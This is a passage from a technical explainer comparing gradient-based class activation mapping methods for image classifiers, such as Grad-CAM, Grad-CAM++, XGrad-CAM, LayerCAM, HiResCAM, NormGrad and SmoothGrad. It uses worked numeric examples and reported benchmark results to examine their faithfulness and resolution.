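Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over the whole grid, and HiResCAM doesn't average them. Other methods weight the average, restrict it to part of the grid or leave out some of the gradients. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) notes that the resulting weights can be scalars, with one number per channel, or matrices, with one number per cell.

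The table shows several of these methods applied to the two-by-two example, where A₁ = [2, 0; 4, 0], A₂ = [1, 2; 0, 2], G₁ = [3, 1; 0, 0] and G₂ = [−1, 1; 0, 0]. The class score is 7, and only the top two cells can affect it.

| Method | Weight of an activation | Map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Mean gradient of its channel | [2, 0; 4, 0] | 6 |
| XGrad-CAM | Mean gradient of its channel, weighted by activation | [2.2, 0.4; 4, 0.4] | 7 |
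| Averaging by row | Mean gradient of its channel in the same row | [4, 0; 0, 0] | 4 |
| LayerCAM | Its own gradient, or zero if that is negative | [6, 2; 0, 0] | 8 |
| HiResCAM | Its own gradient | [5, 2; 0, 0] | 7 |

### Grad-CAM++

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) aims to correct Grad-CAM's tendency to make some relevant parts of a picture too faint. Suppose one channel responds to a large dog that covers eight cells and another to a small dog that covers two. Each channel's activations and gradients are 1 on its dog and 0 elsewhere. All ten cells contribute equally to the score, but the mean gradients are 8/Z and 2/Z, where Z is the number of cells in the map, so Grad-CAM shows the small dog a quarter as bright as the large one.

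Grad-CAM++ replaces the mean with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. *Visualizing convolutional neural network for classifying gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae* (2023) gives the formula in full:

w_k = Σ_ij a_kij · ReLU(∂Y/∂A_kij)

a_kij = (∂²Y/∂A_kij²) / (2·∂²Y/∂A_kij² + S_k · ∂³Y/∂A_kij³)

Here S_k is the sum of the channel's activations, and Y is the exponential of the class score y. Chattopadhay and colleagues take the exponential because it has derivatives of every order. In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, the second and third derivatives of y itself are zero almost everywhere. Those of Y are Y·G² and Y·G³, so the coefficient simplifies to

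a_kij = 1 / (2 + S_k · G_kij)

The channel weights are then 8/(2 + 8) = 0.8 for the large dog and 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5 for the small one, so the small dog is now only 1.6 times fainter than the large one. HiResCAM would show both dogs equally bright.

The derivation assumes that the score is a weighted sum of the channels' total activations, with one weight per channel, as Yamauchi spells out in *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++*. This is true of a CAM network, but all the gradients within each of its channels are equal, so a weighted average cannot improve on a plain one. For other networks, the formula is better seen as a heuristic.

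In the two-by-two example, the weights are 3/20 + 1/8 = 0.275 for channel 1 and 1/7 ≈ 0.143 for channel 2. The map, rescaled so that its highest value is 4, is about [2.5, 1; 4, 1]. Channel 2 no longer disappears, because its negative gradient can't cancel its positive one. But the bottom-left cell is still the brightest, even though it has no influence on the score.

Chattopadhay and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as roughly the special case in which every coefficient is 1/Z. The match is inexact because Grad-CAM also averages the negative gradients. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues that removing the negative gradients is the only change that matters. It uses the name Grad-CAM+ for a plain average of positive gradients, and warns that some software implements this method under the name "Grad-CAM".

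Grad-CAM+ and Grad-CAM++ give nearly the same map when S_k·G_kij is much smaller than 2, because every simplified coefficient is then close to 1/2, and a constant factor cancels when the map is rescaled. Such small products are plausible in a network with hundreds of channels that each contribute little to the score. In the small example the products are larger, and Grad-CAM+ gives [2.25, 0.5; 4, 0.5], which is similar but not identical to the Grad-CAM++ map.

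Experiments by Cai also suggest that Grad-CAM+ and Grad-CAM++ are close in practice. One of the tested methods clips negative products of gradient and activation, which is the same as Grad-CAM+ at the final features of a ResNet. Cai multiplied each picture by its map, so that only the highlighted parts stayed visible, and measured the average percentage drop in the predicted class's probability. For a ResNet-18, the drop was 19.86% for Grad-CAM++, 19.84% for the clipping method and 18.73% for Grad-CAM. A lower drop is better, so removing the negative gradients didn't help here.

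If clipping the gradients leaves every channel weight at or above zero, and the activations are also at least zero, no channel can lower the map anywhere, and the final ReLU can't correct this. This may be why Grad-CAM++ placed more of its map in the hidden strip than Grad-CAM did when Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested both on their masked network.

### XGrad-CAM

XGrad-CAM weights each gradient by the activation at the same cell:

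w_k = (Σ_ij G_kij · A_kij) / (Σ_ij A_kij)

Its designers wanted it to have two properties, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues list as sensitivity and conservation. Sensitivity means that a channel's total contribution to the map equals the drop in the score when the whole channel is set to zero. Conservation means that the map sums to the score.

Both properties hold in the two-by-two example. Channel 1 has a weight of 6/6 = 1 and adds 6 to the map, and channel 2 has a weight of 1/5 = 0.2 and adds 1. Removing channel 1 lowers the score from 7 to 1, and removing channel 2 lowers it from 7 to 6. With a nonlinear head, they hold only approximately.

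The weight is the same as Grad-CAM's plus a correction:

w_k = α_k + cov_k / Ā_k

For channel 2, this gives 0 + 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The correction adds the part of the total that Grad-CAM misses, but spreads the result over every cell where the channel is active. XGrad-CAM puts 4.4 of the total of 7 on the two bottom cells, which don't affect the score. The bottom-right cell was dark in the Grad-CAM map.

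Dividing by the sum of the activations can also give a channel a weight much larger than any of its gradients. If a channel has activations of 3 and −2.9 with gradients of 1 and 0, its weight is 3/0.1 = 30. This can't happen after a ReLU, because no activation is negative. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give a version that divides by the sum of absolute activations, which avoids the problem but no longer guarantees the right total when the activations have mixed signs.

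Cai's results fit this explanation. On the final post-ReLU features of a VGG-16, the average drop in probability was 20.4% for XGrad-CAM and 22.7% for Grad-CAM. At the raw output of a ResNet-50's last convolution, where activations can be negative, the drop was 40.0% for XGrad-CAM and 16.9% for Grad-CAM.

### LayerCAM and the position of the ReLU

LayerCAM keeps a separate gradient for every cell but sets the negative ones to zero. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022) gives the formula:

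L_ij = ReLU( Σ_k ReLU(G_kij) · A_kij )

LayerCAM aims for a more finely detailed map and can also combine maps from several layers, as *Poly-CAM* (2022) explains. Like HiResCAM, LayerCAM gives zero to any cell whose gradients are all zero, so it highlights the right places in the two-by-two example. Its total is 8 instead of 7 because it leaves out the −1 that channel 2 contributes at the top left.

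LayerCAM leaves out negative contributions, which are often what separates one class from another. Suppose a picture shows a cat and a dog, and we want to explain the "cat" score. At a cell on the cat, two channels contribute 6 and −1 to that score, and at a cell on the dog they contribute 3 and −5. HiResCAM gives 5 for the cat and −2 for the dog, and the final ReLU turns the −2 into 0. LayerCAM gives 6 and 3, so the dog is half as bright as the cat even though the dog cell lowers the "cat" score overall.

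Cai shows this on a real photograph of a cat and a dog. The LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ maps for either animal also highlighted the other one. Both methods highlighted the animals even for "yellow lady's slipper", a flower that the network ranked as the least likely class, while Grad-CAM highlighted essentially nothing. Almost any class has a positive gradient for some features at a given cell, so without the negative gradients, the map tends to show where features are strong, which is usually the most prominent object.

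This helps to locate objects but is a serious fault when explaining a class score. Clipping after the sum avoids it, because the ReLU then removes only cells whose net evidence is negative.

Clipping the gradient and clipping the product also give different results when activations can be negative, as in EfficientNet. An activation of −2 with a gradient of −3 contributes 6 to the score. LayerCAM clips the gradient to 0, which makes the contribution 0, while clipping the product would keep the 6. If the gradient is 3 instead, the contribution is −6, which LayerCAM keeps but clipping the product would set to 0.

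ADAPT-CAM, proposed by Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, adds channel weights to the positive gradients. It starts with the sum of each channel's squared gradients, so positive and negative gradients can't cancel. In the two-by-two example, this sum is 10 for channel 1 and 2 for channel 2, whose mean gradient is zero. ADAPT-CAM then compares the sum with a measure of curvature, which is how quickly the gradients change as the activations change. It lowers the weight of channels with high curvature, because a gradient that changes quickly is a less reliable guide to the effect of larger changes in the activations.

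Squaring removes the sign, so the channel weight alone can't show whether a feature supports the class. ADAPT-CAM gets the sign from the gradient at each cell and keeps only positive gradients, so it discards evidence against the class, as LayerCAM does.

### Averaging within windows

A compromise between one weight per channel and one weight per cell is to average over small neighbourhoods. Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, divide each channel's gradients into windows, pool the gradients in each window and enlarge the result to the original grid:

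L = ReLU( Σ_k Up(Pool(G_k)) ⊙ A_k )

The symbol ⊙ stands for cell-by-cell multiplication. Pool takes either the mean or the maximum in each window. Windows of one cell give HiResCAM. If a single window covers the whole grid, the mean gives Grad-CAM, and the maximum gives the maximum-gradient variant that Selvaraju and colleagues tried in their ablations.

Averaging gradients within small windows could smooth out differences between neighbouring gradients without mixing those from opposite sides of the picture. In VGG-16, for example, max pooling passes a gradient back to only one cell in each block of four, and averaging over the block would spread that gradient across all four cells.

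Whether this works depends on where the windows fall. In the two-by-two example, averaging the gradients over each row and applying each mean to its whole row gives [4, 0; 0, 0]. Both bottom cells are correctly zero because all the gradients in their row are zero. But channel 2's gradients of −1 and 1 still cancel in the top row, so the top-right cell loses its contribution of 2.

Averaging by column gives [2.5, 1; 6, 1], which is worse than Grad-CAM's map. The bottom-left cell is even brighter because it shares a window with the largest gradient, and the total is 10.5. Averaging within windows helps when the gradients inside each window are similar, which window size alone doesn't ensure.

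Taking the maximum by row gives [7, 2; 0, 0]. At the top left, this replaces channel 2's gradient of −1 with the neighbouring cell's 1, so evidence against the class becomes evidence for it. A window's maximum is at least as high as its mean, so maximum pooling tends to highlight larger areas.

Hasany and colleagues observed this on sample photographs. They kept only the parts of each picture where the map exceeded 0.2, ran the network on what remained and measured how well its new prediction for the chosen region matched the original. Maximum pooling kept more of the picture and gave better matches than mean pooling, which failed completely in some cases. But a network should reproduce its prediction more easily when given more of the picture. The result therefore shows that the mean-pooled maps sometimes left out necessary context, but it doesn't show that the maximum better estimates each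 cell's contribution.

### When the output belongs to a place

Hasany and colleagues developed their method for segmentation, where averaging hides which cells could affect the labelling being explained. Seg-Grad-CAM, the usual adaptation of Grad-CAM to segmentation, sums the class scores of the pixels in a chosen region, backpropagates this sum and averages the gradients over the whole grid.

Suppose a picture contains two similar cars, and a channel that responds to wheels has an activation of 4 at one cell on each car. The gradient of the score for the left car's pixels is 1 at the left cell and 0 at the right one, and these values are swapped for the right car's pixels. If these are the only two cells, the channel's mean gradient is 0.5 in both cases, so Seg-Grad-CAM produces [2, 2] for either car. HiResCAM produces [4, 0] for the left car and [0, 4] for the right one.

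The same error is easy to miss in image classification, because the question is whether the picture contains a car, and both cars could be evidence for that. When the question is about only one of the cars, a map that highlights both is visibly wrong.

Hasany and colleagues compared maps for single objects in everyday photographs and for parts of organs in abdominal scans, using three segmentation networks. Seg-Grad-CAM's maps showed little sign of the chosen region, while maps made with small pooling windows were concentrated near it. The small-window maps also agreed better with RISE, which uses no gradients and measures how the prediction changes under thousands of random masks. This evidence is mostly visual and covers only a few examples, and Hasany and colleagues concede that their maps can be too narrow to include everything the prediction depends on.

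Object detection raises the same problem, since a detector gives each object it finds its own box and class score. Yamauchi and Ishikawa's Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM keeps the channel's mean gradient but multiplies it by a "space map" with a value for each cell:

L_ij = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A_kij · |G_kij| / max|G_k| )

In the two-by-two example, the space map for channel 1 is [1, 1/3; 0, 0], and the result is [2, 0; 0, 0]. The bottom-left cell is now dark, but so is the top-right cell, because channel 2's mean gradient is still zero.

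Yamauchi's newer version, Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++, replaces the mean with Grad-CAM++ weights, modified to count only activations in the region of the detected object. This restores channel 2. However, the space map uses absolute gradients, so a cell with a strongly negative gradient gets as much credit as one with an equally strong positive gradient.

Yamauchi tested the methods on the Faster R-CNN detector with photographs from COCO. The table shows how often the map's brightest point fell inside the object's true box, and what share of the map's total value fell inside that box.

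| Method | Brightest point in box | Share of map in box |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.9% | 12.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 64.9% | 15.0% |
| Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++ | 98.1% | 74.3% |

The location of the gradients mattered much more than how the method averaged them. Adding a space map to Grad-CAM raised the share of the attribution map inside the box by 60 percentage points, while switching to Grad-CAM++'s channel weights raised it by only about 2 points, with or without a space map.

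Localization is a more informative test here than in image classification, because this detector computes each object's class score from features inside a proposed box. Most of the Grad-CAM map must therefore have been on features that the score didn't use directly. Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM also did better in a test that deleted pixels in order of importance. The class probability, averaged over the deletion, was 0.071 for Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM and 0.201 for Grad-CAM. A lower average means that the important pixels were ranked earlier.

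### Adding up the channels

Even without averaging over space, each cell has one product of gradient and activation per channel, and the map must have a single number per cell. HiResCAM adds these products, keeping their signs. At the top-left cell of the example, the products are 6 and −1, so their sum is 5.

Letting opposite products cancel is correct for measuring how the whole cell affected the score, but not for determining whether the network found anything relevant there. One could instead show the positive and negative evidence in two separate maps, which are [6, 2; 0, 0] and [1, 0; 0, 0] in the example. Subtracting the second from the first gives the HiResCAM map.

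Rebuffi and colleagues compare ways of combining channels by extending their thought experiment about an extra layer that leaves the activations unchanged. They take each cell's contribution to the change a training step would make to that layer's parameters, then reduce this contribution to a single number.

If the layer multiplies each channel by 1, a cell's contribution is a list of the products of its activation and gradient in each channel, and summing the list gives HiResCAM. If the layer instead adds 0 to each channel, the contribution is the list of gradients, and taking the largest absolute value gives a classic saliency map.

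Their own method, NormGrad, is based on a hypothetical layer that can also mix channels. Each cell then contributes a table of numbers, made by multiplying each channel's gradient by every channel's activation. At the top-left cell, the gradients 3 and −1 and the activations 2 and 1 give 6, 3, −2 and −1. A simple sum would be hard to interpret, so NormGrad takes the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. This equals the norm of the gradients times the norm of the activations, or √10·√5 ≈ 7.1.

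The following table compares the options at the top-left cell. The last column shows the result for the opposite score, −y, which flips the sign of every gradient. In a network with two classes, −y could be the score of the other class.

| Way of combining channels | Score y | Opposite score −y |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 5 | −5 |
| Sum of positive products | 6 | 1 |
| Largest absolute product | 6 | 6 |
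| Norm of the products | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| NormGrad | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The last three give the same value for both scores, so their maps for two opposite classes would be identical. They show how strongly a cell is involved in the decision but not which class it supports. With more than two classes, the gradients aren't exact opposites, so the maps can differ, but they still don't show the sign.

Rebuffi and colleagues acknowledge that NormGrad is less class-selective for this reason. They also propose a selective version, which sets negative products to zero before taking the norm. At the top-left cell, it gives 6 for y and 1 for −y, the same as the sum of positive products, because only one product is positive in each case. When several products are positive, the norm gives more weight to a few large ones than to many small ones. For example, one product of 4 and four products of 1 have the same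 sum, but their norms are 4 and 2.

The pointing game results for ResNet-50 fit this account. With each method at its best layer, the brightest point fell on the right object in 90.2% of cases for the signed sum, 87.4% for selective NormGrad and 84.6% for NormGrad. On a harder subset, in which the object is small and the picture also contains another class, the figures were 81.9%, 77.0% and 72.2%. The gap between the signed sum and NormGrad was therefore 9.7 points on the harder subset, up from 5.6 overall. NormGrad also mixes channels, unlike the signed sum, so the missing sign may not explain the whole gap.

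The signed sum isn't always better, though. For plain gradients without activations, the largest absolute value scored 83.9% on the full set and the signed sum scored 80.0%. Adding the gradients of different channels measures the effect of raising every feature at a cell by the same amount, which is a strange change to make to an image. Adding the products of gradients and activations makes sense because each product estimates a contribution to the same score.

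Rebuffi and colleagues also measured the correlation between each method's maps for the classes that a VGG-16 ranked most and least likely, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They wanted the correlation to be close to zero, because the least likely class is normally absent from the picture. Methods that use a signed sum, including Grad-CAM, had negative correlations. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned that evidence for one class counts against the other. If so, the negative correlation correctly describes the network, and zero is the wrong value to aim for.

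### What the Shapley value implies for the weights

Most of the methods so far started as a formula and were justified by the maps it produces. Cai instead derives the weights from the Shapley value, treating the cells as players.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- A cell that never changes the payoff gets nothing.
- Two cells that always add the same amount get equal shares.
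- The shares add up to the payoff with all cells present minus the payoff with none.
- If the payoff is a weighted sum of two others, each share is the same weighted sum of the corresponding shares.

Calculating it exactly requires the payoff for every possible set of cells, and even a 7 by 7 grid has about 560 trillion sets. Cai therefore approximates the payoff by a Taylor expansion around the actual activations. As explained earlier, the first-order approximation gives HiResCAM. The second-order approximation changes the weights to

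W = G − ½ · H · A

Here A is the list of all activations, and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the payoff with respect to every pair of activations. The formula estimates what the gradient would be if all activations had half their actual values, which is a natural choice for measuring a change that starts at zero. It requires only one more backward pass than HiResCAM, because the software can compute H·A without building H.

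For example, when both features of the function y = x₁² + x₁·x₂ equal 1, the gradients are 3 and 1, and H·A is also 3 and 1. The corrected weights are 1.5 and 0.5, which are the exact Shapley values and match the result from integrated gradients.

The correction is exact for any quadratic function but fails when the score saturates. In the earlier case where a second layer stops the score of the two-by-two example from rising above 4, the gradients and second derivatives are all zero, so both of Cai's approximations give a map of zeros. The true Shapley values are [3, 1; 0, 0]. The top-left cell adds 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes after the top-right cell, which averages to 3.

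The remedy in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, integrated gradients on the feature map, came close to this with [2.86, 1.14; 0, 0]. It gives the Aumann–Shapley value, a related rule that scales up all the cells together instead of adding them one at a time.

The second-order correction makes little difference for many convolutional networks. A head made of linear layers and ReLUs has second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so with the class score as the payoff, the corrected weights are the ordinary gradients. Any difference in Cai's tests on such networks must come from the softmax, which is part of the payoff Cai uses. The gains were small. At the final features of a ResNet-50, keeping only the highlighted parts of a picture raised the predicted class's probability for 40.05% of pictures with Grad-CAM and 40.17% with the correction.

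Cai's framework also includes Grad-CAM through a second type of explanation, which replaces each channel's weights with their mean to keep more of the pattern in the feature maps. The framework describes Grad-CAM's averaging but doesn't derive it from the Shapley value, whose first condition Grad-CAM can violate.

The theory is clearer about where to put the ReLU. A cell's Shapley value is the sum over channels, and a positive sum means that the cell raised the payoff on balance. The ReLU should therefore come after the sum, as in Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, rather than before it, as in LayerCAM.

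It leaves open what the payoff should be. Cai recommends the class score plus the logarithm of the class's probability. For methods that are linear in the gradients, this is the same as combining the maps of all classes:

E = E_c + Σ_m p_m · (E_c − E_m)

E_c is the map for the class in question before the final ReLU, and E_m and p_m are the map and probability of every other class m. If a cell on a dog contributes 2 to the "cat" score and 7 to the "dog" score, and the probability of "dog" is 0.4, its value for "cat" becomes 2 + 0.4·(2 − 7) = 0. A map of the cat score alone would still show the dog. Both maps can be faithful, since the map of the cat score explains why that score is high, and the adjusted map also takes into account why "cat" beats the alternatives.

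In Cai's tests, the choice of payoff had a larger effect than most choices about pooling. For Grad-CAM on a ResNet-18, the average drop in probability was 30.2% with the class score and 18.7% with the combined payoff. Part of this improvement may come from larger highlighted areas. The total value of the maps also rose by about 40%, and a map that leaves more of the picture visible usually preserves more of the probability.

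## Why are deep-layer maps coarse and pixel maps noisy?

A map's resolution depends on the layer it explains, not on how the method pools the gradients. At any given layer, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce grids of the same size, but the pooling rule determines what can vary from one cell to the next. These effects are easy to confuse because Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer and gradient times input normally uses the pixels, so comparing the two methods changes both the layer and the pooling.

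### Grid size and receptive fields

VGG-16 has five stages of convolutions, with a pooling step between stages that halves the width and height of the grid. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the last convolution of each stage has these dimensions:

| Stage | Grid | Distance between cells | Width of receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 by 224 | 1 pixel | 5 pixels |
| 2 | 112 by 112 | 2 pixels | 14 pixels |
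| 3 | 56 by 56 | 4 pixels | 40 pixels |
| 4 | 28 by 28 | 8 pixels | 92 pixels |
| 5 | 14 by 14 | 16 pixels | 196 pixels |

The distance between cells is the width of the picture divided by the width of the grid, so in a picture 224 pixels wide with a grid 14 cells wide, the cells are 16 pixels apart. The last layer of a ResNet has a 7 by 7 grid, with cells 32 pixels apart. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that the coarse grid may be why one of their Grad-CAM maps missed some bicycles, which are very thin.

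Enlarging the map doesn't add detail, because bilinear interpolation, the usual method, fills in the pixels between two cells with weighted averages of their values. If the cells have values of 4 and 0, a pixel a quarter of the way across gets 3 and one halfway across gets 2. The map would show the same smooth slope whether the evidence faded gradually or stopped abruptly at the edge of an object.

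Overlapping receptive fields blur the map further. Neighbouring cells in the last stage share 180 of the 196 pixel columns in their receptive fields, so their values depend on largely the same part of the picture. Even in the third stage, where cells are only 4 pixels apart, a cell's value can depend on parts of the picture up to 20 pixels away.

### One weight per channel at shallow layers

Computing Grad-CAM at an earlier layer gives a finer grid but a worse map. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this on the classifiers VGG-16 and AlexNet with the class "tiger cat", and found that maps from shallower layers located the cat progressively less well. In a 200-layer ResNet, most neighbouring layers gave similar maps, but the maps changed more where the network reduced the grid size. Grad-CAM failed to locate the animal at the earlier, finer grids.

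They judged these maps by eye, but Dong and colleagues measured something similar on PASCAL photographs. The overlap between VGG-16's Grad-CAM maps and the true outlines of objects was 10.1% at the first stage, then 10.9%, 11.7% and 14.0%, and 25.3% at the fifth.

Selvaraju and colleagues attribute the decline to shallow layers having small receptive fields and responding mainly to local features. An edge detector, for example, is active all over the picture, so a single weight works even less well for it than for the fur channel that responded to both a cat and a dog.

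In the extreme case, applying Grad-CAM to the pixels would produce one weight each for red, green and blue. The map would be a weighted sum of the three colours, which is essentially a black-and-white copy of the photograph.

In *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) compared methods at the same layers of a VGG-16. They blurred the half of the pixels with the lowest importance in each map and measured the average percentage drop in the class's probability. A smaller drop is better.

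| Method | Weights | 14 by 14 | 28 by 28 | 56 by 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | One per channel, from gradients | 44.5% | 72.9% | 83.8% |
| Score-CAM | One per channel, without gradients | 32.6% | 51.2% | 57.1% |
| LayerCAM | One per cell, from positive gradients | 24.3% | 27.3% | 30.8% |

All three methods used the same activations, so the shallow layer can't explain most of Grad-CAM's decline. Score-CAM uses no gradients but also declined sharply, which suggests that the problem is the single weight per channel. The comparison with LayerCAM doesn't isolate the effect of averaging because LayerCAM also discards negative gradients.

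The last layer doesn't always give the best map, even for methods with a single weight per channel. *Poly-CAM* tests such maps at five layers of a ResNet-50, using weights that come from masking the picture rather than from gradients. The test adds pixels to a blurred picture in order of importance, which should quickly raise the class's probability, and removes them from the original in the same order, which should quickly lower it. The score is the average probability during insertion minus the average during deletion, so higher is better. It rose from 0.33 at the last layer, which has a 7 by 7 grid, to 0.39 one stage earlier, at 14 by 14, then fell to 0.37, 0.27 and 0.22 on the finer grids.

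### Why pixel gradients are noisy

LayerCAM keeps a separate gradient for every cell, but it still did slightly worse at shallower layers. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to "shattered gradients", a problem Balduzzi and colleagues described in 2017. In a deep ReLU network, the gradient can change abruptly when the input barely changes.

This happens because the gradient jumps whenever one of the ReLUs switches on or off. Consider the function

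t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The tent function t(x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying it three times, t(t(t(x))), gives a small deep network whose output rises and falls four times between x = 0 and x = 1, with slopes of 8 and −8. The output is 0.96 at both x = 0.12 and x = 0.13, but the gradient is 8 at the first point and −8 at the second. If x were the brightness of a pixel, hardly anyone would notice the difference between 0.12 and 0.13. Each additional layer doubles the number of linear pieces and their steepness, so ten layers would give 1,024 pieces with slopes of 1,024 and −1,024.

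Although trained networks are less regular, this example shows what "noise" means here. The gradient of 8 at x = 0.12 is correct, but it describes the function only up to x = 0.125, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if the pixel changed noticeably.

The ReLUs also make the heatmap of a single picture speckled. The gradient at a pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the class score. The paths from two neighbouring pixels involve different filter weights and partly different ReLUs, so the two sums can have very different sizes or even opposite signs.

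Layers that shrink the grid add regular patterns. Suppose a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time (a stride of two). Along each row, it covers every second pixel twice and the pixels in between once. In two dimensions, it covers each pixel four times, twice or once. If all the filter's weights and the gradients at all its outputs were 1, the pixel gradients would repeat the pattern [4, 2; 2, 1] across any picture. The zero gradients from max pooling add gaps to the pattern.

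In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) argue that gradients are often contaminated by high-frequency artefacts, spurious patterns that change over very short distances. Their method, FORGrad, filters the map to remove spatial frequencies above a cut-off chosen for each network architecture. They report that this consistently improves gradient-based methods.

A crude filter of this kind would average the gradients over each block of two by two pixels. In the stride example, this would replace the pattern with 2.25 everywhere. Like Grad-CAM, such a filter averages over locations, but only over a few pixels at a time, so the map can still vary across the picture. However, it makes the map cleaner by lowering its resolution, so it also blurs real evidence that is as fine as the artefacts, such as a thin wire.

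Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, tested FORGrad independently and found small gains. The insertion-minus-deletion score rose from 0.374 to 0.407 for integrated gradients, from 0.294 to 0.308 for plain gradients, and from 0.343 to 0.354 for Grad-SHAP, a related method. These gains are uncertain because the table labels all the scores as ResNet-50 results, but the unfiltered scores are identical to averages over four networks that appear elsewhere in the paper. If the filtered scores are for the ResNet-50 alone, the comparison is between one network and an average over four.

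### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad addresses shattered gradients by averaging the gradient over n copies of the picture, each with different random noise ε added:

S_i = (1/n) Σ_m ∂y/∂x_i (x + ε_m)

SmoothGrad averages each pixel's gradient separately over many noisy copies of the input, without directly blurring the map. This average approximates the gradient of the average score over such copies, so SmoothGrad in effect explains a smoothed version of the network.

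The amount of smoothing depends on the size of the noise. In the three-layer example, adding and subtracting 0.002 at x = 0.12 gives two points with a gradient of 8, so averaging them changes nothing. Doing the same with 0.02 gives one point with a gradient of 8 and another with −8, which average to zero. Too little noise leaves the speckle in place, while too much hides real but narrow responses or produces pictures unlike those the network was trained on.

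SmoothGrad doesn't remove the pattern from the filter with a stride of two, because averaging can't cancel a pattern that is the same in every noisy copy. FORGrad would work better there.

SmoothGrad adds only noise to the gradients, so the detail in its maps comes from the class score. In the *Poly-CAM* experiments, SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies had an insertion-minus-deletion score of 0.34 on VGG-16, compared with 0.26 for gradient times input and 0.40 for Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, the scores were 0.33, 0.28 and 0.35. Averaging may not explain all of SmoothGrad's advantage over gradient times input, because SmoothGrad also does not multiply the gradients by the input.

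Surprisingly, SmoothGrad was the least stable method in those experiments, which measured how much a map can change when the picture changes very slightly. On VGG-16, this measure was 5.68 for SmoothGrad, 0.61 for gradient times input and 0.06 for Grad-CAM. This may be because SmoothGrad draws new random noise each time, so even two maps of the same picture differ, especially if 50 copies are too few for such heavy noise.

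### Guided Grad-CAM

Another approach is to combine a coarse map that depends on the class with a fine one. Whether the result explains more about the network depends on where the fine detail comes from. For example, multiplying a Grad-CAM map by the output of an ordinary edge detector would produce a sharp picture with no more information about the network than the Grad-CAM map alone.

Selvaraju and colleagues' Guided Grad-CAM nearly does this. It enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the picture and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map. For "tiger cat", the result highlights the cat's stripes, ears and eyes but not the dog next to it. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as showing why the network chose that particular kind of cat.

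The Grad-CAM paper tested whether people could tell which class a map was explaining. The test used PASCAL photographs containing objects from exactly two categories, with maps for 90 combinations of image and category. Crowd workers, 43 in all, judged which of the two categories the maps depicted, giving nine answers per map in total. They were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Deconvolution scored 53.33% alone and 61.23% when combined with Grad-CAM.

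Guessing between two categories would be right half the time, so guided backpropagation alone gave the workers no useful information about the class. Even with Guided Grad-CAM, they were wrong in almost four cases out of ten. The study shows that Grad-CAM adds class information to a fine map, but it didn't test Grad-CAM alone, so it doesn't show whether the fine map adds anything to Grad-CAM.

The correlation with occlusion maps does allow that comparison. It was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.254 for Grad-CAM, so the fine detail barely changed it. This isn't conclusive, because occlusion covers whole patches and can't show whether individual stripes mattered.

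Guided backpropagation hardly depends on the class and draws convincing outlines even when the network's parameters are random. The detail in Guided Grad-CAM therefore seems to come mostly from image structure, while the class score mainly determines which region the map shows. The stripes could appear in the map even if the network had not used them.

### Combining maps from several layers

The simplest way to combine layers is to enlarge their maps and add them up. When Dong and colleagues tried this with Grad-CAM on VGG-16, the overlap with the true outlines fell from 25.3% for the last stage alone to 22.8% for the last three stages and 21.6% for all five. In a sum, a shallow map can make a pixel bright even if the deep map is dark there.

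Dong and colleagues got better results by removing negative and small positive gradients before averaging. Summing all five stages then gave an overlap of 28.3%, and on industrial surface defects the overlap rose from 25.7% for ordinary Grad-CAM to 35.4%. LayerCAM reached 30.8% on the photographs with five stages, up from 26.1% with one. These overlaps don't measure faithfulness.

Poly-CAM instead multiplies the maps, starting with a map of the last layer and working backwards. At each earlier layer, it computes a weighted sum of the feature maps, divides each value by the mean of its local block, and multiplies the result by the enlarged map from the deeper layer. The deeper map therefore sets the average importance of each block, and the earlier layer's activations determine how to distribute it within the block. Suppose a deep cell has a value of 4 and its block in the finer layer has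 values of 3, 1, 0 and 0. The block's mean is 1, so the new values are 12, 4, 0 and 0, which average 4 (ignoring interpolation).

Without the division by the local mean, *Poly-CAM*'s maps shrink to a few high-contrast features such as eyes and mouths. This suggests that contrast in the feature maps can strongly affect the result. The added detail is mostly image structure, because the class affects it only through the weight of each channel. An edge can become bright because such edges generally count towards the class, even if the network didn't use that one.

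On VGG-16, combining all five layers raised the insertion-minus-deletion score from 0.42 to 0.46, while the first layer alone scored only 0.26. On ResNet-50, the combination scored 0.39, up from 0.33 for the last layer. But the single map with a 14 by 14 grid also scored 0.39, so by this measure the finer layers did not improve the ResNet-50 result.

Region-CAM, which averages importance within regions of similar features, depends even more explicitly on image structure. It finds these regions from shallow layers, and Cai and Abhayaratne point out that the boundary information in those layers is the same for every class. The sharp edges in a Region-CAM map therefore can't show which edges the class score depended on.

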